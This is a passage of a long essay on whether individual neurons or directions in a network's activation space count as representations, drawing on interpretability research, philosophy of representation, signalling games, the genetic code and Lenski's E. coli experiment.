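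The networks' dynamics became more alike as the task got harder, which fits Yamins and Nayebi's argument that hard tasks leave fewer solutions. But the measure of dynamics compares the activity of whole networks, so it doesn't show that individual neurons became more alike. The weights became less alike. The networks were equally good, but they could respond differently to longer sequences, so they were not functionally equivalent.

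The effect of width seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, who found that matched neurons agreed no better in wider networks. But widening a network normally weakens feature learning, and Huang and Rajan prevented this by holding its strength constant. They also studied a different kind of network and didn't compare individual neurons' responses. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) complain in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* that most studies in this area use a handful of models, one dataset and one measure of similarity, which makes such disagreements hard to settle.

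### How much depends on the seed

Premise 2 is nearly true of the residual stream's coordinates, and it fairly describes what most individual neurons respond to, but it is false of the small group of neurons that reappear across training runs. For directions, its truth depends on whether it refers to the whole space or to single features. Rotation aligns the residual streams of separately trained models well enough to reconstruct their activations, but it leaves the entries of learned dictionaries only moderately correlated. Some of that disagreement may come from the dictionaries, which can differ even when researchers train them on the same network.

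If Dravid and colleagues are right about which features get their own neurons, chance should matter least for the features that help most with the task. A neuron for commas would then be likely to reappear in other networks, but a neuron for Nonna Anna's face probably wouldn't, unless she appears in a large share of the training pictures. A network without that neuron could still have a direction for her face. In the early layers that Li and colleagues studied, when a neuron had no single counterpart in another network, a few of that network's neurons together could often predict it.

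## What it takes for a state to represent something

If one random seed gives a network a single neuron that responds to Nonna Anna's face, and another seed spreads that response over many neurons, the first network has its neuron by luck. By premise 3, having that neuron isn't a fact about what the network represents. Whether this follows depends on what it means to represent something, which philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about. But in most of their accounts, how a neuron arose matters less than how the rest of the network uses it.

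### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers use the word "feature" both for a vehicle (the state that represents) and for its content (what the state is about). A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a direction in a model's activation space or the presence of the bridge in the input. Which contents a model has learned to represent is a separate question from which of its states are the vehicles.

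Two networks can have the same contents and different vehicles. In the original album network, one unit tracks whether Anna is in the picture, while in the second network a combination of both units tracks this. So retrained networks may represent the same things even when their neurons differ.

The form of a vehicle does not determine its content. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) gives the example of the word "barn", which means a farm building in English but "child" in Swedish. Shea therefore groups vehicles by how a system processes them, so that states it processes in the same way have the same content. A vehicle in the brain can be a pattern of firing across many neurons. The same pattern might represent a place during one task and a past event during another, if the brain processes it differently each time.

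### Information and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scientific meanings of "representation" into three levels. At the loosest level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A neuron can easily meet this standard. In the second album network, the value of unit 2 is odd (1 or 3) when Anna is in the picture and even (0 or 2) when she isn't, so the unit carries complete information about whether she is there, even though its values look hard to interpret. An invertible change to a layer can be undone, so the layer as a whole carries the same information before and after, and that information gives no reason to prefer one basis over another.

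The next level requires the information to be in a usable form. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which objects a person is looking at, but the brain needs further processing to extract it. Researchers usually check for usability by testing whether a weighted sum can read out the property. Unit 2 fails this test on its own because no cutoff separates odd values from even ones. The two units together pass because twice unit 1 minus unit 2 isolates her presence.

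A nonlinear change can make a property unreadable by a linear probe without losing any information. If the original album network exchanged the hidden states of its two outdoor pictures, Anna's pictures would have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the others would have (1, 1) and (0, 0). No weighted sum with a cutoff separates these pairs. An invertible *linear* change never causes this problem, because a probe with different weights can read the property from the new states. Linear readability can therefore differ between codes that carry the same information, but it is the same for all rotations of a code.

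Baker and colleagues warn that the test may be too permissive for brains. Biological neurons usually have few connections, so a rotated code might need connections that the brain doesn't have. A receiver connected only to unit 1 could find Anna in the original album network but not in the second. This is a reason to favour particular axes in a brain, but it hardly applies to a standard transformer, whose weight matrices connect every coordinate of the stream to every MLP neuron.

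At the strictest level, the system must use the information that the state carries. Neuroscientists say a brain area called MT represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes a monkey's judgments about which way dots are moving. Another area might carry the same information without affecting those judgments.

The way a network uses its hidden activations does favour some directions over others. The output weights of the original album network are (3, 1), so changing the hidden activations by (1, −3) changes the score by 3 − 3 = 0. In the second network, the output weights are (5, −2), so the direction that doesn't affect the score is (2, 5).

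Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. When they polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, some said they used a looser notion of representation in their publications than in their own thinking, and nobody reported the opposite. Use matters most for the argument about luck, because researchers who say that a neuron represents a face usually want to explain what the network does. Use gives premise 3 no support, because the directions that affect the output depend on the weights the network has, whatever seed produced them.

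### Senders and receivers

If a representation is something a system uses, it needs a user. For Baker and colleagues, the user is whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task in question. It could be a whole animal, one brain area or something outside the system. For instance, a security system could use a person's brain waves as a password, regardless of what they represent in the brain. Similarly, a researcher might use a probe direction that no later layer of the network uses.

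The philosopher Rosa Cao asks in *Signaling in the Brain* (2022) what the brain's functional units are. If the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units are whatever sends and receives them. Neurons are the usual candidates, but they aren't the obvious unit even in a brain. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit the description of senders and receivers more neatly, and other cells, such as astrocytes, may also send signals.

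Looking for receivers gives different results in different parts of an artificial network. In an MLP layer, each ReLU receives only one neuron's weighted sum, so this approach favours the axes of individual neurons.

The receivers of a ReLU layer's outputs are units in later layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of many of those outputs, and its weights define a direction. Units that read the residual stream also each read along a direction. An MLP layer with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions reads four times as many directions as a basis would contain, so its use of the stream picks out specific directions but not a basis.

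### What makes a state about one thing rather than another

Knowing that a system uses a state doesn't settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and helps the frog catch prey, but researchers still debate whether the tectum's activity represents food or just small moving objects.

Mistakes raise a similar problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state as a dog, the state correlates with both dogs and badly lit horses. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state means "dog" and is wrong about the horse, or means "dog or badly lit horse" and is right both times.

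Shea's solution is to ask which correlation explains the system's success. A state F carries information about a condition G if P(G | F) differs from P(G). This information is *exploitable* if the difference holds for a single reason across some range of cases. Suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, of a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who fell ill after eating green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by accident, because the two correlations have different causes.

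For Shea, a state's content is the exploitable information that helps explain how the system performs its *task functions*. These are outcomes that the system achieves reliably in varied conditions, and that evolution, learning, survival or deliberate design has reinforced. Because learning counts, Landau and Keren suggest that the account can cover language models, which never evolved. If training rewarded a network for recognizing dogs, the state's correlation with dogs explains the network's success, and the response to the horse is an error. The network's history matters because it determines the task, but the account doesn't require that training could have found only one solution.

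The account also covers states that vary by degree. Someone who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings gives the age can date a forty-two-ring tree without having seen one before. Similarly, the value along a direction could represent how positive a review is, if the value rises with positivity and later layers rely on this.

Shea doesn't require a representation to have one dedicated consumer, so his account suits a residual stream that many layers read. On his account, what a state represents depends on how the system processes it, which can help decide whether the vehicle is a neuron or a larger pattern. If later layers treat the activity of a polysemantic neuron that responds to Korean text differently depending on which other neurons are active, the vehicle for "Korean" is the combination rather than the neuron. The selective JavaScript neuron in Pythia is a better candidate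 for a vehicle, but its selectivity shows only that it carries usable information. Researchers would also have to show that later layers use that information.

### Tests for language models

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these ideas into tests. In these tests, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activation vectors that part of a model produces across a task's inputs. A single vector, such as (3, 1), is informative only relative to some way of decoding the whole set.

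Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe can test the first criterion. If a sentence's subject is equally likely to be singular or plural, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its number. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences then shows that the pattern carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

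To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher reduces that information, leaves the rest intact as far as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" a probability of 1%. If the probabilities changed to 50% each, that would suggest the model had been using the number of the subject. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not suggest this, even if the model performed worse, because it would still favor the singular verb.

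Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT's activations represent "waltzes" as a verb, and changes them so that probes classify the word as a noun while the probes' outputs for other properties stay the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

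The album networks show how such a correction depends on the axes. If an earlier stage mistakes Anna's sister for Anna, an outdoor picture of the sister gets the hidden state (1, 1) and a score of 4 instead of 1. In the original network, setting unit 1 to zero corrects the score and leaves the outdoors unit unchanged. In the second network, the same mistake produces the state (2, 3), and changing a single unit can't correct the score without also changing the layer's reading for "outdoors". Lowering unit 1 to 1.4, for example, brings the score down to 1 but raises that reading from 1 to 1.6. Subtracting 1 from both units corrects the score and keeps the reading at 1. Both networks misrepresent the sister as Anna, using a single unit in the first network and a direction across both units in the second.

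Harding treats the whole pattern as the vehicle, so the claim that the hidden layer represents Anna's presence can be true of both networks, however their axes happened to turn out. This claim is less specific than the one about unit 37 in Shalizi's example, because one pattern can have many contents at once and the claim doesn't identify which part of the layer is responsible for each.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts much of this but objects to defining representation relative to a task, because that makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. It also argues that the possibility of error needn't be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. Without that criterion, though, Fodor's puzzle needs another solution.

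### When every algorithm fits every network

*Causal abstraction* extends such tests from single properties to whole algorithms. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as whether Anna is present, and a map that links each variable to states of the network. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the state linked to a variable with the corresponding state from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

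A perfect score on the test doesn't show where in the network the variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that if an algorithm matches a network, it also matches the network produced by an invertible change of coordinates. So "Anna is present" passes the test in both album networks, if the map can combine units.

The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds. Researchers who allow only maps that select neurons assume that neurons are the vehicles. Those who allow maps that rotate the layer first assume that the vehicles are directions or groups of directions. Those who allow any invertible function also allow for nonlinear codes. It is therefore hard to use the test to decide neutrally between neurons and directions, because researchers already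 assume an answer when they choose a kind of map.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if there are no limits on the map. The two most important conditions are that different inputs leave different states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. An unlimited map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the state, looks up the value of the algorithm's variable, and, when the researcher changes that value, finds a state that leads to the output the algorithm would give. We learn nothing about the network from such a match, because the map itself can carry out the algorithm.

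They also tested this in practice. In one task, a small network was trained to decide whether the items in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, the match to the most natural algorithms became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant variables. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and the most complex maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network. But an algorithm that began by copying the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear maps were still too small.

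Another task was to work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the recipient should be Juana. Nonlinear maps perfectly matched untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched it almost perfectly from the start. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

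### Limits on the map

The "dilemma" in the title is that linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, while nonlinear maps can fit anything, and researchers have no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Shea's and Harding's accounts deal with part of the problem. Both tie representation to a task that the system performs, and an untrained network doesn't perform the task, so it has no success for a representation to explain. But this requirement doesn't help with the networks in the theorem, which do solve the task.

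One response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which operations on the network count. According to the paper, there were no known examples of pretrained large language models representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The lack of examples supports the linear limit for language models only provisionally, since researchers who use linear methods are less likely to find exceptions.

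Linear maps can also mislead by joining causally unrelated features to imitate a variable that the researcher has proposed (*Parasite Features*, 2026). In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Restricting the maps to rotations reduces this risk, but some tasks need more flexible maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses linear maps that can't lengthen a vector, so they can't amplify weak signals. Even so, more than one map may link the same network to the same algorithm.

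Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one, and different descriptions of a network may likewise suit different purposes. This makes it less worrying that several maps fit, but a lookup table is still inadequate because it can't predict new cases.

A good way to test a map is to apply it to new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. This result fits Shea's requirement that a correlation hold for a single reason, because a map that has memorized names doesn't capture such a reason. The test isn't a complete solution, because the nonlinear maps did work on new examples that were more like their training data.

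The receiver can also limit what a state represents. Baker and colleagues compare a code that only a special decoder can read to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for those who have the key. Harding accordingly counts only probes that could plausibly decode the activations the way later layers do, and prefers linear and small ones, but leaves open exactly which qualify. A neuron in the next layer computes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function, so it can't use information that takes an eight-layer map to extract. Several layers together can decode more, so the limit is tightest for the first layer that receives the state.

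## Arbitrary codes in language, signalling and the cell

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, though nothing about the dots requires this, as Stegmann (2015) notes in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*. An operator who hears three dots and writes T has still made a mistake. Premise 3 denies that a matter of luck can be a fact about what a network represents. The main reply is that many things plainly represent something even though they could have represented something else, and chance often decided which. In a simple game, we can count the alternatives and see where chance comes in.

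### A game with several perfect codes

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969. A sender sees which of *n* states the world is in and sends one of *n* signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of *n* acts. Each state has exactly one right act. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

In a perfect code, the sender uses a different signal for each state, and the receiver answers each signal with the right act. The sender can pick any of *n* signals for the first state, any of the remaining *n* − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives *n*! perfect codes. With two states there are two:

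| State | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal 1, answered by act 1 | Signal 2, answered by act 1 |
| 2 | Signal 2, answered by act 2 | Signal 1, answered by act 2 |

With three states there are 6 perfect codes, and with ten there are over 3.6 million. All of them work equally well, so the signals' meanings are purely conventional, as Skyrms (2008) explains in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. But the sender and receiver still need to use the same code. If the sender follows code A and the receiver follows code B, the receiver chooses the wrong act every time.

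### How chance picks the code

In the book draft *Signals* (2008), Skyrms asks how players could arrive at a code without first agreeing on one. In one model, successful strategies spread within a large population of senders and another of receivers. A strategy's share of its population grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population's average payoff.

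Suppose a share *p* of the senders and a share *q* of the receivers follow code A, while the rest follow code B, and the two states are equally likely. A sender who follows code A succeeds with probability *q*, and one who follows code B succeeds with probability 1 − *q*. The equations for the two populations are then

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1) and d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1).

Code A therefore spreads among senders whenever most receivers follow it, and among receivers whenever most senders use it. If *p* + *q* starts above 1, both populations end up with code A, and if it starts below 1, both end up with code B. For example, if half the receivers start with code A, both populations end up with code A when 51% of senders start with it, and with code B when 49% do. The rules favour neither code, so the outcome depends entirely on the starting point, much as Nonna Anna's unit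 depends on the starting weights.

Skyrms also describes two individuals who learn by trial and error. The sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state and draws a ball from it to choose a signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball from it to choose an act. After a success, each player adds another ball of the same colour to the urn just used. Mathematicians have proved that, with two equally likely states, the pair settles on a perfect code with probability 1. Two pairs that start with identical urns can end up with different codes because their early draws differ.

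### Codes that get stuck

Chance can also affect how good a code is. If one of two states is much more common than the other, receivers may come to choose the act that suits the common state, whatever signal they receive. Senders then gain nothing by signalling accurately, and no code develops.

With three states, evolution can stall at a partial code even when all the states are equally likely. Skyrms gives this example:

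| State | Signal | Act | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Signal 2 is unused, but a sender who tried it in state 2 would gain nothing, because the receivers here would also respond to it with act 3. The players therefore succeed two-thirds of the time. In simulations, a non-negligible share of starting points lead to partial codes, although random mutation can sometimes help populations escape them.

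Signal 1 resembles a polysemantic neuron because it occurs in two states that call for different acts. When there are more signals than states, several signals can instead share one state. In simulations with two states and three signals, players always learned to communicate efficiently, but often kept two signals for the same state.

A code can be stable even when a better one is available. Suppose a sender's payoff falls by 0.3 for using signal 1 in state 2 or signal 2 in state 1. Code B always uses these pairings, and code A never does. But a sender who switched to A while everyone else kept using B would get the wrong response every time, so a population that uses B keeps using it. Receivers can still learn the state of the world from B's signals.

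### The genetic code as a frozen accident

The best-studied natural code is the one cells use to make proteins, which are chains built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid. The cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, a sequence of four kinds of base (A, C, G and U). Each group of three bases, called a codon, specifies the next amino acid or marks the end of the chain. There are 64 codons, so most amino acids have more than one. The codon CAC specifies histidine, but Maynard Smith (2000) observes in *The Concept of Information in Biology* that there is no chemical reason why it could not specify glycine instead.

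This freedom exists because a codon doesn't attach directly to its amino acid. A transfer RNA (tRNA) molecule connects them, binding to the codon at one end and carrying the amino acid at the other. *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) mentions an altered tRNA from the bacterium *E. coli* that still accepted tyrosine although its codon-binding end had changed to match a codon that normally means "stop".

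Crick considered two extreme explanations for why nearly all organisms use the same genetic code. The first is that each amino acid has a chemical fit with its codons. The second, the "frozen accident" theory, is that chance assigned the codons in a common ancestor of all life. The code then stayed the same because any later change would have altered many proteins at once and probably killed the organism.

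Crick's own proposal was less extreme. He suggested that early cells probably used only a few amino acids, and that each new one took over codons from an existing one. The change damaged existing proteins least when the two amino acids were chemically similar, so similar amino acids ended up with similar codons. The code could be orderly, then, even if the particular assignments were mostly accidental. Crick also suggested that it might be stuck at a local minimum, like the costly signalling code.

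### Signals and their receivers

The biologist Jacques Monod found the same kind of freedom in how cells switch genes on and off, and called it *gratuité*, or gratuity. In *E. coli*, a protein called a repressor normally binds to the DNA and switches off the genes for digesting the sugar lactose. When lactose is present, it binds to a different part of the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor lets go of the DNA. Because the two binding sites are separate, evolution could in principle have connected almost any small molecule to almost any gene.

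Maynard Smith calls such molecules symbolic, and argues that they carry information because receivers evolved to respond to them. In one experiment, biologists activated a mouse gene for eye development in the developing leg of a fruit fly. The leg grew a fly's eye, because the fly's own genes responded to the signal. Maynard Smith denies that an enzyme that speeds up a reaction carries a message, because it has no evolved receiver.

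In *Information in Biology* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that arbitrariness can explain so much, because any cause can look arbitrarily related to its effect if there are enough steps between them. Each binding event in protein production is ordinary chemistry, and the link between codon and amino acid seems arbitrary only when we skip the steps in between. The same is true of a deep network, where changing an intervening layer could change the distant effects of almost any hidden unit.

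*On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) accepts that genes code for the order of amino acids, but not that they code for traits of whole organisms, such as camouflage. Someone who orders an extra-large pizza, knowing that this will make the delivery late, causes the delay but doesn't order it. Similarly, if a neuron's activity eventually changes a model's answer, the change isn't automatically part of what the neuron represents. Godfrey-Smith adds that genes would code for amino acid sequences whatever their evolutionary history. If that's right, a code still counts as one even if luck played a part in how it arose.

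### What an adapter does

In *Chemical Arbitrariness and the Causal Role of Molecular Adapters*, Lean (2019) tries to explain what is special about arbitrary relations without counting steps. On this account, arbitrary relations depend on adapters, molecules such as tRNA that connect two otherwise unconnected things. An adapter is an *intermediate* cause, because once we fix which tRNA arrives, the codon makes no further difference to which amino acid the cell adds. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA is only a *cooperating* cause. Copying requires it, but nothing we do to it would make the DNA's sequence irrelevant to the RNA's.

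An adapter must be more than an intermediate cause. Lean distinguishes the machinery of a production line from the half-finished products that pass along it, but admits that the difference is hard to express in purely causal terms.

But codes don't need to be arbitrary. Stegmann examined how scientists used the word "code" in the 1950s, before anyone knew the genetic code. In George Gamow's first proposal, amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped holes in DNA, so a given hole could not have specified a different amino acid. Gamow and Crick still called the scheme a code because it would have explained how one sequence produces another. So a code can be arbitrary, but arbitrariness isn't what makes it a code.

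### Another code was possible, but would it have worked as well?

Lean distinguishes two senses in which the genetic code could be arbitrary. It is *chemically arbitrary* if chemistry allows other codes, and *functionally arbitrary* if other codes would have served the organism equally well. The tRNA experiment supports chemical arbitrariness but provides no evidence about functional arbitrariness.

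Biologists have tested the second claim by estimating how much harm errors would do. If the cell misreads one base of a codon, it may add the wrong amino acid, which does less harm if it is chemically similar to the right one. *A quantitative measure of error minimization in the genetic code* (Haig and Hurst, 1991) compared the natural code with random codes that had the same amount of redundancy. *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (Freeland and Hurst, 1998) also took into account that some misreadings are more common than others, and found that only about one random code in a million did better than the natural one.

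Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023) searched a much larger set of codes in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*. They explain that most earlier studies kept the natural code's blocks of codons and only shuffled which amino acid went with which block. This allows 20! codes, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. They instead let almost any codon specify any amino acid, which allows about 10⁷⁹ codes. They estimated that one in 10²⁰ of these was more robust than the natural code.

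The sets are so large that even these tiny fractions contain many codes. One in a million of the smaller set is about 2.4 trillion codes, and one in 10²⁰ of the larger set is about 10⁵⁹. The robust codes that Omachi and colleagues found fell into four clusters with different arrangements of amino acids. About 23% of the sampled codes that were as robust as the natural code belonged to the natural code's cluster. In simulations, the cluster that evolution reached depended on the path it took.

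The natural code is also well short of the best possible. *Evolution of the genetic code* reports that simple swaps of amino acids could improve it, and *The optimality of the standard genetic code* finds that it compares much less favourably with the best codes a computer can find than with random ones. It is also unclear whether natural selection favoured robustness. Crick thought the advantage was too small to have shaped the code, and *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* (Novozhilov and Koonin, 2009) notes that robustness might be a by-product of other forces.

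Some organisms and cell parts use other codes. In human mitochondria, for example, the codon UGA specifies tryptophan instead of "stop". The known variants typically differ from the standard code in only one or a few codons. *Do universal codon-usage patterns minimize the effects of mutation and translation error?* (Marquez, Smit and Knight, 2005) reports that all of them resist errors better than random codes do. The variants confirm that the code could have been different and that the accident isn't completely frozen, but they don't show that any code would do.

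The genetic code is chemically arbitrary, but a typical alternative would not have worked as well. Biologists can disagree about how much of the code is due to chance and still agree on which amino acid CAC specifies.

Lean doesn't discuss neural networks, but the distinction helps with premise 1. The counterpart of chemical arbitrariness in a network is that the architecture allows a different arrangement of units. Premise 1 is stronger, because it says the other arrangement does the same job. This is true of rotations in a linear network, but not of those that Brown and colleagues applied to an image classifier. The classifier's neurons are more like the genetic code, where alternatives exist but most of them work less well.

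### Do later layers play the part of transfer RNA?

We can also apply Lean's test to the original album network, whose score is 3 times unit 1 plus unit 2. The output unit that applies the weights is a better candidate for the adapter than the weight of 3 that connects Anna's unit to the score. Changing that weight to 5 only changes how much her unit matters, so the weight is a cooperating cause. But if we fix the output unit's value, Anna's unit makes no further difference to anything that depends on the score.

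In a deeper network, a later unit's incoming weights determine which states affect it, and its outgoing weights determine what it affects, much as one end of a tRNA binds the codon and the other carries the amino acid. Training can change either set of weights without changing the other. The unit with its weights is like machinery, while its activation on one picture is more like a half-finished product.

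The comparison is weaker in one important way, because a codon specifies the same amino acid whatever its neighbours are, whereas a later unit in a network usually adds up the activity of many earlier ones. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), where h₁ is 1 if Anna is in the picture and h₂ is 1 if it was taken outdoors. The unit responds only to outdoor pictures of Anna, so a table giving h₁ and h₂ separate meanings would not describe how the unit uses them.

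Both cases still need evidence of a receiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) accepts that the protein-making machinery reads gene sequences, but argues that nothing in an embryo reads a message about the structure of a whole limb. Similarly, showing that later units respond to unit 37 doesn't show that any of them responds to it as a sign of Anna's face. Accounts that define representation by use therefore require tests of what the later layers do.

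### Who decides what counts as a signal?

The basic signalling game is a weaker reply to Shalizi than it first appears. Its *n*! codes differ only in which signal goes with which state, so they correspond to networks whose units have swapped places. Shalizi is concerned with alternative networks in which no single unit tracks Anna.

Another of Skyrms's games comes closer. There are four states, and each of two senders can see only which half of them the world is in. The receiver has to combine their signals. We can adapt this to the album by letting the states be the four kinds of picture:

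| Picture | Anna? | Outdoors? | Exactly one of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, indoors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outdoors, no Anna | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anna, outdoors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Any two of these questions are enough to identify the picture. If the senders answer the first two, one of them reports whether Anna is there. If they answer the last two, neither sender reports this, but the receiver can still work it out by combining their signals. Skyrms fixes what each sender observes, but he mentions models in which this also evolves. In those models, chance could decide which questions the senders answer.

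This is very close to the case that worried Shalizi. If the first sender says "yes" exactly when Anna is in the picture, and the receiver relies on this, the signal is about her, even though the senders could have divided the work differently. Premise 3 gives the wrong answer here, so it fails as a general rule about representation. Shalizi's fallback position, that unit 37 represents the face by chance, is more plausible than the strong conclusion.

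But the game is defined with two senders, each with its own signals. That definition assumes an answer to what counts as a signal, which defenders of the strong conclusion dispute in a network. A similar problem arises in the cell, because the same RNA can be divided into three-base codons in different ways. The sequence CAUCAUCAU specifies histidine three times if the cell starts at the first base. If it starts at the second, the next two codons are both AUC, which specifies isoleucine. The ribosome, which assembles proteins, moves along the RNA three bases at a time from a particular starting point, so the division into codons isn't an observer's choice.

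Before biologists knew this, Gamow and Crick also considered overlapping codes, in which one base belonged to several codons. These were rival claims about the mechanism, and experiments could decide between them. Experiments can also decide between neurons and directions where the network treats the two differently. A ReLU divides a layer into neurons much as the ribosome divides messenger RNA into codons. A purely linear layer has no such mechanism, so the comparison with codes doesn't support the claim that its individual units are its representations.

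It also doesn't show that a finding about one network applies to others. Biologists who learn what CAC means in one species can usually assume that it means the same in another, because both inherited the code from a common ancestor. Networks trained from different seeds have no common ancestor, so the role of unit 37 in one is no guide to the role of unit 37 in another. Brown and colleagues found that networks agree better when they share their early layers. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model are more like related species, and a neuron's role in one is at least a reasonable first guess about its role in the other.

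## What evolutionary contingency shows about features that training need not have produced

Many traits besides the genetic code might never have evolved if a few early events had gone differently. This kind of luck doesn't deprive a trait of its function, so it doesn't support premise 3. But biologists have also learned that it's easy to be wrong about a trait's function when they see only the finished organism.

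### Replaying the tape of life

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to a distant point and letting it run again. He expected a very different living world each time, probably without anything like humans. Biologists call an outcome *contingent* if it depends on a history that could have gone differently.

The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould used "contingency" in two senses, as Blount (2011) explains in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*. In one sense, identical starting points can lead to different outcomes. In the other, the outcome depends on which earlier events occurred. Both senses have counterparts in training. Two runs with the same starting weights but different data orders are replays from one starting point, while a run with new starting weights begins from a different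 one.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, replied that natural selection leaves only a few good options, so lineages with different histories keep arriving at the same ones. In *Evolution*, he cites the flagellar motor, which drives the whip-like tails of many microbes and evolved separately in bacteria and archaea. Neurons that reappear in networks trained from different random seeds are the closest parallel. Gould and Conway Morris disagreed about how often evolution repeats itself, but a trait that doesn't repeat can be just as useful as one that does.

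### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can replay the evolution of bacteria, though not the whole history of life. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless genetic marker. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it multiplies a hundredfold. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later revive to replay evolution from that point.

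According to Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, all 12 populations, each in its own flask, evolved faster growth and larger cells over more than 65,000 generations. Many of the same genes mutated in several populations, though rarely at the same place in the gene. Similarly, retrained networks reach nearly the same accuracy with neurons that mostly don't match.

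The main exception is the ability to eat citrate. The growth medium contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began to eat it. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by generation 65,000.

The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the final step possible. Blount and two colleagues tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from many points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, the starting generation shouldn't matter. But citrate users evolved again only from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Blount found none among 8.4 trillion cells of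 the original strain, so its rate of producing them is very probably below one in 2.8 trillion. Another 9 trillion cells, grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations, produced none either.

Sequencing showed that the last step was a duplication of DNA that put a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is active in the presence of oxygen. Whether this helped depended on the rest of the genome. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports later experiments on why the ability took so long to evolve. The ability was slightly useful in the original strain, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more useful and outcompeted it. Some of those mutations then made the ability harmful, and it became useful again only after further mutations.

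Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, doubt that the long wait has much to do with contingency. Other experiments have produced more citrate users, although Blount and colleagues point out that this took prolonged selection for that one ability. How contingent a trait is therefore depends on the conditions of the replay. The same must be true of a network's features, since a unit that rarely appears with one dataset or optimizer might appear in almost every run with another.

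### Lucky traits can have functions

The citrate transporter's function is clear, regardless of why the transporter was so improbable. It brings food into the cell, and the bacteria's numbers grew several-fold once evolution had improved it.

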